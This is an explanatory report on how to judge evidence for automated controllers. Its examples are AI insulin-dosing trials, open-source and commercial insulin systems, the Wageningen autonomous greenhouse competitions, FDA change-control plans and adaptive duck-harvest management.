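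The AIDANET system can work without announcements and uses a network small enough for existing devices. In a 2025 pilot, six adults used it for a week and their usual treatment for another week, in random order. Time in range was 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual treatment, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% and 0.9%, respectively. With six people, differences this size could easily be due to chance.

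During the AIDANET week, participants also counted carbohydrates on one day and used a simpler way to announce meals on another, so at most five days tested AIDANET without any meal announcements. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a time in range of 57.1% on the carbohydrate-counting day, well below the average for the week. Extra information about meals should help a controller, so the low figure probably reflects the small sample of six people on a single day.

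Some controllers of this kind use reinforcement learning. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review of systems that work without meal announcements, describes one that researchers tested on virtual patients.

### Trials in type 2 diabetes at home

Most people with type 2 diabetes who take insulin adjust their dose at home. The University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) reports on 30 people who took insulin once a day. One group followed weekly advice from an algorithm that analysed the previous two weeks of glucose sensor data. The other adjusted the dose from their own blood-sugar checks. Over 16 weeks, the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% with the algorithm and from 50.2% to 55.3% without it.

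The algorithm group gained 16 percentage points more, or nearly four hours a day, which is a large effect for a weekly message. But the advice came with a glucose sensor, so some of the benefit may have come from people seeing their own readings. A comparison group with sensors and no algorithm, as in the Control-IQ trial, would separate the two effects. Novo Nordisk, which makes the insulin used in the trial, funded the study, and the university acknowledges longer and larger trials are needed.

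*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports a separate 13-week trial of Control-IQ+, a version of the automated pump software, in 319 people. This trial did give the comparison group sensors. HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points with the pump and 0.3 without it. The researchers could not rely on the earlier results in type 1 diabetes alone, because people with type 2 usually still make some insulin and respond less to what they inject.

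### Rare harms and slow ones

A trial large enough to measure time in range can be far too small to detect rare harms, because every patient provides days of glucose readings but very few have a severe event. In the iNCDSS trial, no patient had a finger-prick reading below 40 mg/dL. However, the 75 patients in the AI group spent at most 375 days in the trial between them, or about one patient-year. By the rule of three, seeing no severe lows in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to about three per patient per year, which would be unacceptably high.

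Longer trials have the same problem. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* cites a 13-week trial of Control-IQ in 102 children aged two to six. The 68 children using the automated system had two episodes of severe low glucose and the 34 without it had one, a rate of about 12 per 100 patient-years in both groups. But the true rate with the system could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 42, so the trial can't show whether the system prevents most severe lows or causes many more. One child using the system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin.

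Settling such a question can require thousands of patients. Suppose severe lows normally occur twice per 100 patient-years and a new controller doubles that rate. A trial would need nearly 1,200 patient-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A six-month trial would therefore need about 4,700 people across both groups, 28 times as many as took part in the 2019 Control-IQ trial.

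Other harms and benefits take too long to appear. People want good glucose control mainly to avoid damage to their eyes, kidneys and nerves, which develops over years. Time in range is a stand-in for that damage, and a five-day trial is too short to measure even HbA1c properly. A controller that raises doses slightly too far each week could look excellent for the first month. The iNCDSS patients also ate standard hospital meals, so the trial did not test the doses against the irregular meals many of them would have eaten at home.

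### Who gets into a trial

Randomisation makes the groups in a trial comparable with each other, but not with everyone who might use the controller later. The iNCDSS team screened 305 people and enrolled 149. The trial excluded pregnant women and people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections or planned surgery. It also excluded patients whose glucose was high because of acute stress or steroid drugs, an exclusion that Ying and colleagues list as a limitation. These patients' insulin needs can change quickly, and an automatic recommendation might be most useful or most dangerous for them.

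Many device trials also have a run-in period before randomisation, in which people show that they can use the equipment. In *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, 102 people started the run-in and 86 were randomised, none of whom withdrew afterwards. A run-in is sensible because people who drop out halfway make a trial hard to interpret, but the low dropout rate then covers only people who had already shown they could cope with the device. Here it leaves out the 16 who did not reach randomisation.

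The straightforward remedy is to run separate trials in new groups. Zhongshan Hospital began one in April 2024 and planned to test an AI insulin system on 140 patients in general wards, where the doctors are not diabetes specialists (WhichTrial).

### A result for one version

Developers can change software every few weeks, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. The randomised trial of iNCDSS tested a version trained on records up to October 2018. The last patients joined in September 2022, and the results appeared in May 2025. Retraining the model on newer records in the meantime would have produced a different controller, which the trial would not have tested.

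If each new version is tested only against the previous one in a small noninferiority trial, small losses can add up unnoticed. Suppose each of three successive versions is 3 points worse than the one before. Each could pass a large enough trial with a 6-point margin, but the third would be 9 points worse than the original. Comparing every version with the original, or with good current treatment, would expose the decline.

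Most updates are too small to justify a new trial. Developers can run the old and new versions on the same stored readings and see where the doses differ. If the doses rarely differ, the old trial remains good evidence. But small differences can grow in a closed loop, so developers should also run the new version in a simulator.

A controller that keeps learning from its user is even harder to test in a trial. After a few months, each patient's controller has a slightly different policy, and no trial has tested any of them. A trial can test the learning procedure, but only for as long as the trial lasts, so a 16-week trial wouldn't show what the controller might learn in its second year. A fixed limit on the total dose helps because it applies whatever the controller learns.

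## Growing trials in greenhouses and fields

A developer can leave an untested controller in charge of a crop for months, because the worst likely result is a lost harvest. Space is the main limit on these trials, since each controller needs its own climate and one tomato crop can fill a greenhouse for half a year. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a competition that Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands has run four times since 2018. The university planned a fifth edition for 2026, according to its *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*.

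In each edition of the greenhouse competition, five teams and a reference group each ran a 96-square-metre compartment with the same equipment. They competed mainly on net profit, which the organisers calculated from the harvest, fixed prices and the measured use of energy and other supplies. The crop changed each time, and a data scientist on the project says in Wageningen University & Research's *Greenhouse competition* that the organisers left "less and less room for manual adjustment".

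### Cucumbers, 2018

*Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) describes the first trial, which ran from August to December 2018. The teams' algorithms chose settings for heating, vents, screens, lamps, carbon dioxide and irrigation, and an ordinary greenhouse computer operated the equipment. The teams themselves chose the planting density, and most relied on experts' rules to decide how many leaves to prune. Greenhouse staff pruned, picked and measured the plants. Dutch growers managed the sixth compartment in their usual way.

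One team, Sonoma, earned €24.78 per square metre, 17% more than the growers' €21.18. The other four earned less than the growers: iGrow €20.03, The Croperators €17.15, AiCU €15.10 and deep_greens €7.38. All these profits look high because they leave out the cost of the greenhouse.

Sonoma won mostly by using a lot of artificial light while electricity was cheap. Its software used reinforcement learning, but the team relied on a hand-written policy and did not let it keep learning during the trial. Hemming and colleagues point out that growers could apply the lesson about light without any AI. The result is therefore at least as much evidence for a lighting strategy as for AI control.

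### Cherry tomatoes, 2019 to 2020

The second trial lasted from December 2019 to May 2020. The algorithms again set the climate and irrigation, and each team sent staff weekly instructions on pruning and the number of stems. Sweeter tomatoes sold for a higher price. The table gives the results from *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*, by Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2020).

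| Controller | Income (€ per m²) | Net profit (€ per m²) | Heat used (MJ per kg of tomatoes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatoes | 37.22 | 6.86 | 12.9 |
| AiCU | 35.27 | 6.27 | 18.5 |
| DIGILOG | 35.09 | 3.59 | 12.8 |
| IUA.CAAS | 33.00 | 3.35 | 25.9 |
| The Automators | 36.73 | 3.19 | 25.3 |
| Dutch growers | 35.56 | 3.10 | 33.0 |

*Analyses of results*, the organisers' slides by Elings, de Zwart and colleagues, concludes that all the AI teams outperformed the human growers. Two teams won by a wide margin, but the other three finished within €0.49 of the growers. The Automators' lead of €0.09 was worth about three of the more than 1,300 cherry tomatoes produced per square metre.

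One decision may have lowered the growers several places in the ranking. Shortly before they cut off the tops of the plants in April, they doubled the number of stems from four to eight per square metre. At the competition's labour price, the four extra stems cost about €1.40 per square metre over the remaining six weeks. The growers picked more fruit, but the tomato paper reports that the change reduced their profit overall. If it reduced their profit by more than €0.49 per square metre, they would have finished third without it.

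The growers' working conditions also changed during the trial. *Team AuTomatoes wins Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* (2020), a news item from the company that supplied the data link, reports that the coronavirus outbreak forced the growers to work "autonomously" too, presumably remotely.

The timing of the comparison also mattered. In an update on 3 April, eight weeks before the trial ended, Wageningen University & Research (2020) reported that nobody had yet made a profit. If the trial had stopped then, all six results would have been losses, and their ranking might have been different.

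Hemming and colleagues conclude that no team achieved fully autonomous control, because every team kept people involved in the decisions. The trial compared growers with teams of people and software, not with software alone.

### Lettuce and a practice crop, 2022

For the third edition, the organisers wanted full autonomy. The algorithms set the climate and decided when to space out the plants and when to harvest them. Staff carried out those decisions and managed the water and nutrients. Each manual intervention in an algorithm cost its team €1 per square metre.

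The teams first planted a practice crop on 2 February. None of them made a profit, according to Urban Ag News' *Artificial intelligence can grow a lettuce crop autonomously* (2022), because the lettuces were poor or took too much energy to grow. Some crops had severe grey mould or tip burn, which damages the leaf edges. The organisers updated their crop simulator with data from all the compartments, and the teams used it to refine their algorithms before planting the scored crop on 3 May.

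The practice crop let the teams fail on real plants without losing the competition, but it grew in very different weather from the scored crop. Lamps supplied 50% to 88% of its light in late winter, while the scored crop got much more sunlight. *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Petropoulou, van Marrewijk and colleagues, 2023) reports that the algorithms timed the practice harvest quite accurately for a target weight of 250 grams, except in two compartments where the plants grew poorly. In the scored cycle, all five teams harvested five to nine days late, while the organisers' reference group was one day late.

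| Controller | Net profit (€ per m²) | Before intervention charges |
|---|---|---|
| Koala | 5.93 | 6.93 |
| Reference | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| DigitalCucumbers | 3.39 | 6.39 |
| VeggieMight | 2.14 | 3.14 |
| CVA | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| MondayLettuce | −0.47 | 1.53 |

Only Koala beat the reference. DigitalCucumbers would have done so without the charges, but its team intervened three times, so €6.39 is not what its algorithm would have earned alone. The team's practice crop was one of the two that grew poorly, yet the team had the highest income in the scored cycle. It may have learned a lot from the practice crop, or one crop's results may not predict the next's well.

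### Dwarf tomatoes, 2024

The fourth edition came closest to testing software alone. According to *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the teams could adjust their algorithms for the first 12 days after planting and then lost access to them until harvest, two months later. The algorithms controlled the climate, irrigation, spacing and harvest date, while staff moved and harvested the pots, checked the equipment and looked for pests. This time the reference was an algorithm written by the organisers, so the trial did not compare AI with human growers.

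The winning team, IDEAS, earned €0.34 per square metre per day. MuGrow earned €0.18, Trigger and the reference €0.13 each, Agrifusion €0.12 and Tomatonuts €0.04. These figures exclude penalties for three interventions. Trigger's algorithm, which watered the plants based on readings from a weighing scale, mishandled the number of pots on the scale and stopped irrigating. Later, Trigger and Tomatonuts each intervened manually to harvest earlier.

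IDEAS won by planting more densely, averaging 39.7 pots per square metre against the reference's 25.3. Its costs per square metre were similar to the others'. With the same costs per square metre and the same value per pot, but only 25.3 pots per square metre, it would have earned €0.13 a day, the same as the reference. The trial therefore mostly tested one decision about spacing, which any grower could copy. The scoring also ignored some drawbacks, such as thin stems and tangled plants that were hard to move.

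### Controller, compartment or luck

With one compartment per team, a leaky vent or a weak batch of seedlings changes that team's profit, and nobody can separate its effect from the policy's. In 2024 the organisers assigned the compartments at random. This prevents favouritism, as it does in a patient trial, but chance differences between compartments do not average out when each controller has only one.

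Measuring more plants does not solve the problem, because all the plants in a compartment share the same air, equipment and controller. The organisers weighed the fruit of 50 dwarf tomato plants per compartment, but treating these as 50 independent tests of the controller would be what Hurlbert (1984) called pseudoreplication. Hurlbert found this error in 48% of the ecological field experiments that used statistical tests. It remains a problem in plant science, according to a *Journal of Experimental Botany* editorial by Rogers and colleagues (2021). The Challenge papers mostly just report each compartment's profit, which is fair, but a reader who concludes from this that one controller is better than another makes a similarly unsupported inference.

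Science Societies' *Crop Science Controlled Environment Research Guidelines* explain that replication lets researchers estimate experimental error directly. The Challenge never ran the same controller in several compartments at once, so any calculation of the number needed has to assume how much profits would vary. Let σ be the standard deviation of profit between compartments under the same controller, and δ the true difference between two controllers. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% test, each controller needs about

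n = 15.7 (σ/δ)² + 1

compartments. The table applies this to the cherry tomato results, with σ at €1 or €2 per square metre. That is roughly 3% or 6% of the growers' income, which seems modest for a six-month crop.

| True difference in profit (€ per m²) | Compartments per controller, σ = €1 | Compartments per controller, σ = €2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.76 (Automatoes and the growers) | 3 | 6 |
| 1.00 | 17 | 64 |
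| 0.49 (DIGILOG and the growers) | 67 | 263 |
| 0.09 (The Automators and the growers) | About 1,900 | About 7,800 |

A repeat with three to six compartments per controller could therefore confirm a lead as large as Automatoes', but no realistic trial could show whether the smallest gap was real. Picking the winner after seeing the results also exaggerates its lead. If all six controllers were equally good and σ were €2, the best of the five teams would beat the growers by about €2.30 on average, and the growers would finish last in one trial out of six. AiCU, the only team name to appear in both of the first two editions, finished €6.08 below the growers with cucumbers and €3.17 above them with tomatoes, though it may have changed its methods in between.

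Growing fast crops is a cheaper way to get more evidence. Lettuce spends about six weeks in the greenhouse, so each of six compartments could grow seven crops a year. If two fixed controllers ran three compartments each and swapped compartments between crops, each controller would complete 21 crops in a year. With σ at €1, that would be enough to detect a difference of about €0.90. Both controllers would face the same weather in every cycle, and each would run in good and bad compartments.

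Competitions can make it harder to isolate a controller's effect when teams also design their own facilities. In a recent Chinese strawberry contest, each of the four finalist teams designed and built its own indoor farm. The teams spent six months building, six months on trial growing and six months on the scored crop, according to Wang Shengnan's *中国农业大学赛博农人团队卫冕第五届多多农研科技大赛冠军* (2026), a report from the winners' university. The long trial period was a sensible precaution. The winners picked the most fruit, 285 kilograms in the last 50 days, but that result reflects the building, the lamps and the growers' skill as well as the controller.

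### Where the crops departed from the simulators

The Wageningen teams could not practise on thousands of real crops, so the organisers supplied two linked models. KASPRO calculates the greenhouse climate from the weather and equipment settings. INTKAM calculates how much sugar the plants make each hour, subtracts what they need to maintain themselves, and divides the rest among roots, stems, leaves and fruit according to how fast each could grow.

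In 2018 the organisers used these models to generate artificial training data. iGrow trained a reinforcement learning policy on simulated cucumbers before moving it to the greenhouse, and finished only €1.15 below the growers. By 2024, simulation also helped decide who could take part. Wageningen University & Research's *Fourth Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge started* describes a first round in which 23 teams competed in a virtual environment for five real greenhouse compartments.

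The models leave out pests, diseases, and shortages of water or nutrients. After the cucumber trial, Hemming and colleagues ran them with each compartment's actual settings. The predicted yields were close to the real ones in five compartments but not in deep_greens', where the remote connection had failed and the plants had received very little water for several days. The lowest profit of the trial was partly due to this water shortage, and a policy trained in the simulator could not learn the effects of such a shortage or how to recover from it.

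Even after the researchers had adjusted the tomato model to the crop, it missed something less obvious, a jump in the harvest during the last two weeks, after the teams had cut off the tops of the plants. A controller that relied on this model would undervalue late fruit and might choose the wrong day for cutting. The researchers also found no relationship in this variety between the saltiness of the nutrient solution and the sweetness of the tomatoes, although growers commonly believe that a saltier solution makes them sweeter. A policy with that belief built in could have made useless adjustments to the salt level.

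The researchers then used the adjusted model to look for better lighting, and it predicted that Automatoes could have earned €1.40 more per square metre and AiCU €3.60 more. Nobody tested these predictions by growing crops, and the calculation ignored how extra light would interact with temperature and carbon dioxide. The figures can help choose what to try next, but they are not evidence that the new lighting would be more profitable.

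Harvest timing went wrong in both later editions. In 2024 all six algorithms harvested 5 to 11 days after the most profitable date, and Maree and colleagues estimate that better timing would have raised profits by 17% for IDEAS and 50% for MuGrow. Part of the delay may have been deliberate, because plants with less than a third of their fruit ripe earned nothing. The cameras also hung above the crop, so leaves hid the lower tomatoes. Lettuce heads looked the same size from above in the last two weeks, even though they kept getting heavier. A simulator can calculate the exact weight or ripeness of every plant, so a policy that times the harvest well in simulation may still fail when it relies on a real camera.

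### From greenhouses to open fields

Maree and colleagues write that, apart from the Challenge's own papers, nobody had described an experiment that tested autonomous control algorithms with full real-world data. This claim seems too strong even for greenhouses, because the cucumber paper cites earlier Dutch trials with tomatoes and sweet peppers in which a computer searched for the best settings every day and applied them automatically.

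None of the four Challenge trials tested a policy outdoors, and their results are a weak guide to how a policy would perform there. The Science Societies guidelines warn researchers not to extrapolate from controlled environments to field crops, partly because plants in containers often differ in size and shape from plants in a field. The controller's task also differs, because an irrigation policy in a field cannot set the temperature or the light, and rain may fall an hour after the crop is watered.

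Field plots are usually much cheaper than greenhouse compartments. Suppose yields under identical management vary between plots with a standard deviation of 10%, and a new irrigation policy raises the average yield by 5%. If researchers assigned the old and new policies to plots at random across the field, they would need about 64 plots for each to detect the increase reliably. If they instead paired neighbouring plots and randomly chose one of each pair to get the new policy, about 34 pairs would be enough, provided that soil differences shared by neighbours account for half of the variance. The plots would need strips of untested land between them, because water and fertiliser can seep from one to the next.

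All those plots would still share one season's weather, so researchers would have to repeat the trial in other years or regions. They could also use these trials to test their simulator by recording its predicted yield for each plot before planting. This is a stricter test than adjusting the simulator to match a crop that has already grown.

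## Records from controllers in everyday use

A trial follows a limited number of people for weeks or months, whereas a controller in everyday use may run for years in thousands of homes. Its records can reveal rare failures and include people who would never have joined a trial. But these people were not randomly assigned to use the controller, so it is harder to tell which outcomes the controller caused.

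Open-source automated insulin delivery is a useful test of such records because the usual order of evidence was reversed. People with type 1 diabetes built the systems and used them on themselves before there were simulator tests, a randomised trial or regulatory clearance.

### Systems that users built

In 2014 a group of patients and carers linked their glucose sensors to their insulin pumps through an algorithm and published the plans online as OpenAPS, the Open Artificial Pancreas System (*Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine*). AndroidAPS later put a version of the same algorithm on Android phones. Loop, an iPhone app from 2015, uses a different algorithm. It forecasts glucose from the insulin already given and the carbohydrates the user enters, then raises or lowers the background dose. Loop may have had up to 9,000 users by February 2020, based on orders for the radio device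 that connects the phone to the pump (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021, *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*).

The first figures came from users. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* (Morrison, Chong and colleagues, 2022) lists the main studies. In 2016 Lewis reported on 18 OpenAPS users, who said their time in range rose from 58% to 81% with the system. In 2019 Braune surveyed the families of 209 children and young people through Facebook groups and found a rise from 64% to 81%. Also in 2019, Melmer used sensor records that 80 users had uploaded. Time in range rose by 9 percentage points for the 34 who also had records from before they used the system.

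Braune's survey would have missed anyone who tried a system, disliked it and left the Facebook group. The people who answered were skilled enough to build a medical device from online instructions, and might have improved their glucose levels with any new tool. Morrison and colleagues found that several studies of this kind acknowledged possible confounders, but none adjusted for them.

### A simulator test after years of use

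Toffanin, Kozak and colleagues (2019), in *In Silico Trials of an Open-Source Android-Based Artificial Pancreas*, ran AndroidAPS on 100 virtual patients from the type 1 diabetes simulator. They tested five configurations over two simulated days and varied the patients' insulin sensitivity by up to 30%. Time in range was about 90% in every configuration.

A developer normally gets the simulator's result before any user data, and so can't yet tell how optimistic it is. Here, user data were already available. Real users spent about 80% of their time in range. They spent about 5% below 70 mg/dL, more than the virtual patients did. The simulated conditions were easier, since the virtual patients did no exercise and received 16 grams of carbohydrate whenever their glucose fell below 65.

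In the simulator, one configuration kept glucose in range about 90% of the time without any information about meals. When other researchers tested AndroidAPS without meal announcements in pigs with diabetes, it kept glucose in range 58% of the time, and Loop did so 35% of the time (*Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes*). Pigs differ from people, so the true human figure could be well above 58%, but the gap is still a reason not to rely on the simulator for this configuration.

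### Following new users from the start

Lum and colleagues avoided some of the weaknesses of the early studies by enrolling people as they started Loop and collecting their sensor data for six months. Time in range rose from 67% to 73% in the 558 people they analysed. The average gain was 6.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.9 to 7.4.

That narrow interval accounts for chance but not for missing people. The team enrolled 799 new users and excluded 241, nearly all because they supplied little or no data. Only 447 people had enough sensor data from before Loop to measure a gain. If the other 352 had gained nothing, the average gain across everyone enrolled would be 3.7 points. To cancel the gain, those 352 would need to have lost an average of more than 8 points, which seems unlikely. Loop therefore probably helped the group as a whole, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

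The participants were also unusual. Of those who gave their income, 70% lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year. The participants' average HbA1c was 6.8% before they started, already below the usual target of 7%. The few with lower incomes or higher HbA1c seemed to benefit about as much, but only 33 had household incomes below $50,000.

Episodes of low blood glucose severe enough that the person needed help appeared to fall tenfold, from 181 per 100 patient-years before the study to 18.7 during it. Much of that drop may not be due to Loop. The earlier figure came from participants' memories of the previous three months, while during the study staff reviewed each event and counted only those they could confirm. People may also decide to try a new system just after a frightening low, in which case their next six months would probably look better than the previous three even if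 the system did nothing.

The later figure is higher than the rates in trials of commercial systems, although the team attributed only one of the 51 events to Loop. Participants were asked about problems in weekly messages, which would catch more events, and they used the system without supervision from clinic staff. Some had also been at high risk beforehand. A trial that excluded such people and closely monitored the rest would have underestimated the rate of severe lows among Loop's users.

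### The randomised trial

*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports a New Zealand trial of 97 children and adults, randomly assigned to AndroidAPS or to a pump and sensor without automation. After 24 weeks, time in range had risen from 61.2% to 71.2% with AndroidAPS and fallen from 57.7% to 54.5% in the comparison group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or more than three hours a day.

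A study of the AndroidAPS group alone would have shown a gain of 10 points. Whatever lowered the comparison group's results probably affected the AndroidAPS group too, and without a comparison group it would have gone unnoticed. The comparison group then switched to AndroidAPS as well, and an analysis of all 48 weeks estimated the benefit at 12 points.

The table compares the trial with the earlier evidence. The 2016 figures use a slightly narrower target range, 80 to 180 mg/dL instead of 70 to 180.

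| Evidence | People | Time in range without automation | Time in range with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own reports, 2016 | 18 | 58% | 81% |
| Online survey, 2019 | 209 | 64% | 81% |
| Simulator, 2019 | 100 virtual patients | – | About 90% |
| New Loop users, 2021 | 558 | 67% | 73% |
| Randomised trial, 2022 | 97 | 54.5% | 71.2% |

The trial confirmed the early users' main claim, that the systems work, and found a benefit close to the 16 points in the 2019 survey. But its participants reached 71%, so a doctor who had promised an ordinary patient the early users' 81% would probably have been wrong. The smaller gain among new Loop users doesn't contradict the trial, because they used a different algorithm and had less room to improve.

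There is less evidence on safety. Nobody in the trial had a severe low or ketoacidosis, but the AndroidAPS group completed only about 20 patient-years in the first 24 weeks. By the rule of three, that rules out rates of severe lows above about 15 per 100 patient-years. Including the continuation lowers the limit to about 5. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023) report in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* that a second randomised trial, in which 20 people used AndroidAPS for four weeks, also raised no safety concerns. That trial was too small to change these figures much.

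### From a community app to a cleared product

Tidepool, a non-profit, took over the Loop code in 2018 and began turning it into a regulated product (T1D Exchange). The FDA cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023 for people with type 1 diabetes aged six and over (FDA, 2023).

The clinical evidence came from the observational study of the home-built version. According to Innolitics, which republishes FDA device files, 872 people began that study, but only 175 counted as the product's intended users, meaning they were old enough, took one of two permitted insulins and stayed within the product's limits on settings at least 90% of the time. Their time in range rose from 62% to 70%. Selecting people partly by how they behaved after starting can bias the result, because a user with poorly controlled glucose might have moved the settings outside the limits to fix it and so been excluded from the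 175.

The evidence later also supported a second version of Tidepool Loop, which DEKA, a pump maker, rewrote in another programming language so that it could run inside a pump instead of on a phone. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company ran both versions on about a million random simulated days, and they gave equivalent results on 99.76% of them. DEKA examined each of the roughly 2,400 remaining days and traced the differences to tiny rounding errors that had pushed a value over a threshold.

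Such a test can't show that the original is safe, because a copy reproduces any flaw in the design. The agency accepted the original's clinical study for the new device but noted that the same uncertainty applied to the new device. It had planned to order a study of Tidepool Loop in everyday use, but that study had not begun because the product was not yet on sale. The agency decided to order one for DEKA's version too.

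### Commercial systems outside their trials

Makers of commercial systems can collect far more data, because their pumps upload records automatically. The largest set in this comparison covers 9,451 users of Control-IQ (*One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*). Their median time in range rose from about 64% before they started using the system to about 74% over the following year. In the pivotal trial, average time in range had risen from 61% to 71%.

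The agreement is encouraging, but the analysis included only people who had uploaded at least two weeks of data before starting and still had records more than 12 months later. Suppose 1,000 people start a system, and 800 gain 12 points and keep using it, while 200 gain nothing and stop using it within a few months. The year-long records would show a gain of 12 points, although the average for everyone who started was 9.6. The users in the records also had the automation switched on 94% of the time, and those who left may have used it much less.

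The records also lack the trial's comparison group, but they provide evidence that the benefit lasts for at least a year in people who keep using the system, which the six-month trial could not show.

Studies that follow trial participants for longer lose fewer people, but they start with a selected group. In the pivotal trial of Omnipod 5, another automated system, time in range rose from 64% to 74% in adolescents and adults and from 52% to 68% in children. *Two Years with a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* reports that it was still 73% and 66% in an extension of up to two years. In France, people who had much poorer control at the start gained nearly 18 points with the same system but reached only 62% (*Extended Use of the Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System in Adults*). They gained more than the pivotal trial's participants, so comparing only the final figures of 62%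 and 74% would wrongly suggest that the system did badly in France.

### Failures outside the algorithm

Many problems in everyday use come more from hardware and the connections between devices than from how well an algorithm chooses doses. In the Loop study, 27% of the issues users reported concerned connections between devices, and another 10% concerned damaged or failed hardware. The one case of ketoacidosis in Control-IQ's pivotal trial followed the failure of an infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin into the body (Innolitics).

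In 2024 Tandem, which makes the Control-IQ pump, recalled version 2.7 of its iPhone app because a fault made the app crash and restart repeatedly. The extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery, so the pump could shut down early and stop delivering insulin. By mid-April the company had received 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths.

The diabetes simulator could not have revealed the battery drain, since it models neither the pump's battery nor the phone. The pivotal trial couldn't have either, because it ended years before that version existed. Running a few dozen real phones and pumps for several days might have revealed it, as might a staged release to a small share of users with an automatic check on battery life.

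In an earlier safety notice, from 2019, the FDA warned people against unauthorised diabetes devices (The Hospitalist) after a patient accidentally received an insulin overdose. The system had reportedly kept giving insulin in response to falsely high glucose readings. A home-built system has no manufacturer to recall it, so the agency could do little more than issue a general warning.

Nobody had published a simulator test of these systems when the overdose happened, and the one that Toffanin and colleagues published later that year would probably have missed the danger. It simulated ordinary sensor noise but not a sensor that reads too high for hours. It also set the limit on active insulin at 10 units, deliberately higher than most users set it, so that the limit would not interfere with the algorithm. In a patient whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, 10 units are enough for a fall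 of 500 mg/dL. A test with a faulty sensor and a realistic limit would have been easy to run if somebody had thought of it.

### Changing an algorithm after approval

Users of an open-source system can install a new version whenever they like, and participants in the Loop study used several variants. But a manufacturer in the United States must make a new submission to the FDA if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and must review and document smaller changes itself. The FDA took 71 days to clear a submission for Medtronic's SmartGuard controller in February 2026, while the French company Diabeloop waited about eight months for its DBLG2 controller.

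US law now offers another route, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects.

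After that, the company can make the listed changes without another submission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the company must follow the plan exactly. The company needs a new submission if an update fails the plan's tests or isn't covered by the plan. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is, and that law covers all types of device, not just those with AI. Similarly, under the European Union's AI Act, changes that a provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

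Tidepool Loop had an early arrangement of this kind in 2023 that let the company add new pumps and sensors if they met agreed criteria. DBLG2, which the FDA (2025) cleared in December 2025, has a full plan, though the clearance letter doesn't list the changes the plan covers. DBLG2 also adjusts its own settings for meals, corrections and background insulin to each patient's history. These adjustments are part of the cleared device, so they need no further permission, but a change to the way the device learns could need it.

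Whether such a plan protects patients depends largely on its tests. If a plan let a company make its controller more aggressive as long as simulated time below 70 mg/dL didn't rise, a dangerous update might have passed with the 2008 version of the diabetes simulator, which produced too few lows. A safer plan would also require the company to release the update to a small group first and compare their records with those of similar users still on the old version. Choosing the early group at random would make that comparison much stronger and take little extra work.

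Frequent updates also make it harder to rely on the evidence for the original approval, as they did for the feral cat device. Diabeloop's trials included 15,325 patient-weeks of data from adults, but the company had collected it with several versions of its software, so it needed real-world records to argue that the older results still applied.

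## Adaptive management of wild populations

Makers of insulin pumps and their regulators treat each change to a controller as needing new evidence. In adaptive management, managers plan for change from the start and use the outcome of each decision to update the models behind the next one. US duck hunting regulation is one of the best-documented examples. The programme started in 1995, a year after a political controversy over hunting rules, according to the Harvest Management Working Group's *2023 Annual Meeting Report* (2024).

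### One year in the duck programme

An optimisation program computes a table of recommended packages of duck-hunting rules. Officials consult the table each year and hear from the states and the public before they set the rules. The program uses several rival models of the duck population, each weighted by the current probability that it is the best of the set. After the officials decide, scientists record how many birds each model predicts. Once crews have counted the birds, the scientists raise the weights of the models that predicted well, lower the others and run the program again.

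Officials also restrict what the program may recommend. In 2003 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service agreed, at the states' request, to rule out closed seasons whenever there were at least 5.5 million mallards. In its population models, closures above that level did little for the long-term harvest. In 2008 the Service stopped counting Alaskan birds in this population and first lowered the limit to 5.25 million to match. In simulations, this change made closed seasons 70% more frequent in the middle of the country, so the Service chose 4.75 million instead.

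### How a count changes the weights

The updating rule is Bayes' theorem. If wᵢ is the old weight of model i, and Lᵢ is how probable that model made the count that the crews obtained, then

new weight of model i = wᵢLᵢ / Σ wⱼLⱼ

The sum runs over all the models, so the new weights add up to 1. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard error σ, a model that predicted Nᵢ birds when the crews counted N has

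Lᵢ ∝ exp( −(N − Nᵢ)² / 2σ² )

Suppose two models start with weights of 0.5 each. One predicts 7.0 million birds and the other 8.0 million, both with a standard error of 0.5 million, and the crews count 7.2 million. The first model missed by 0.4 standard errors and the second by 1.6, which gives relative likelihoods of 0.92 and 0.28. The first model's new weight is 0.92/(0.92 + 0.28), or about 0.77, and the second's is about 0.23.

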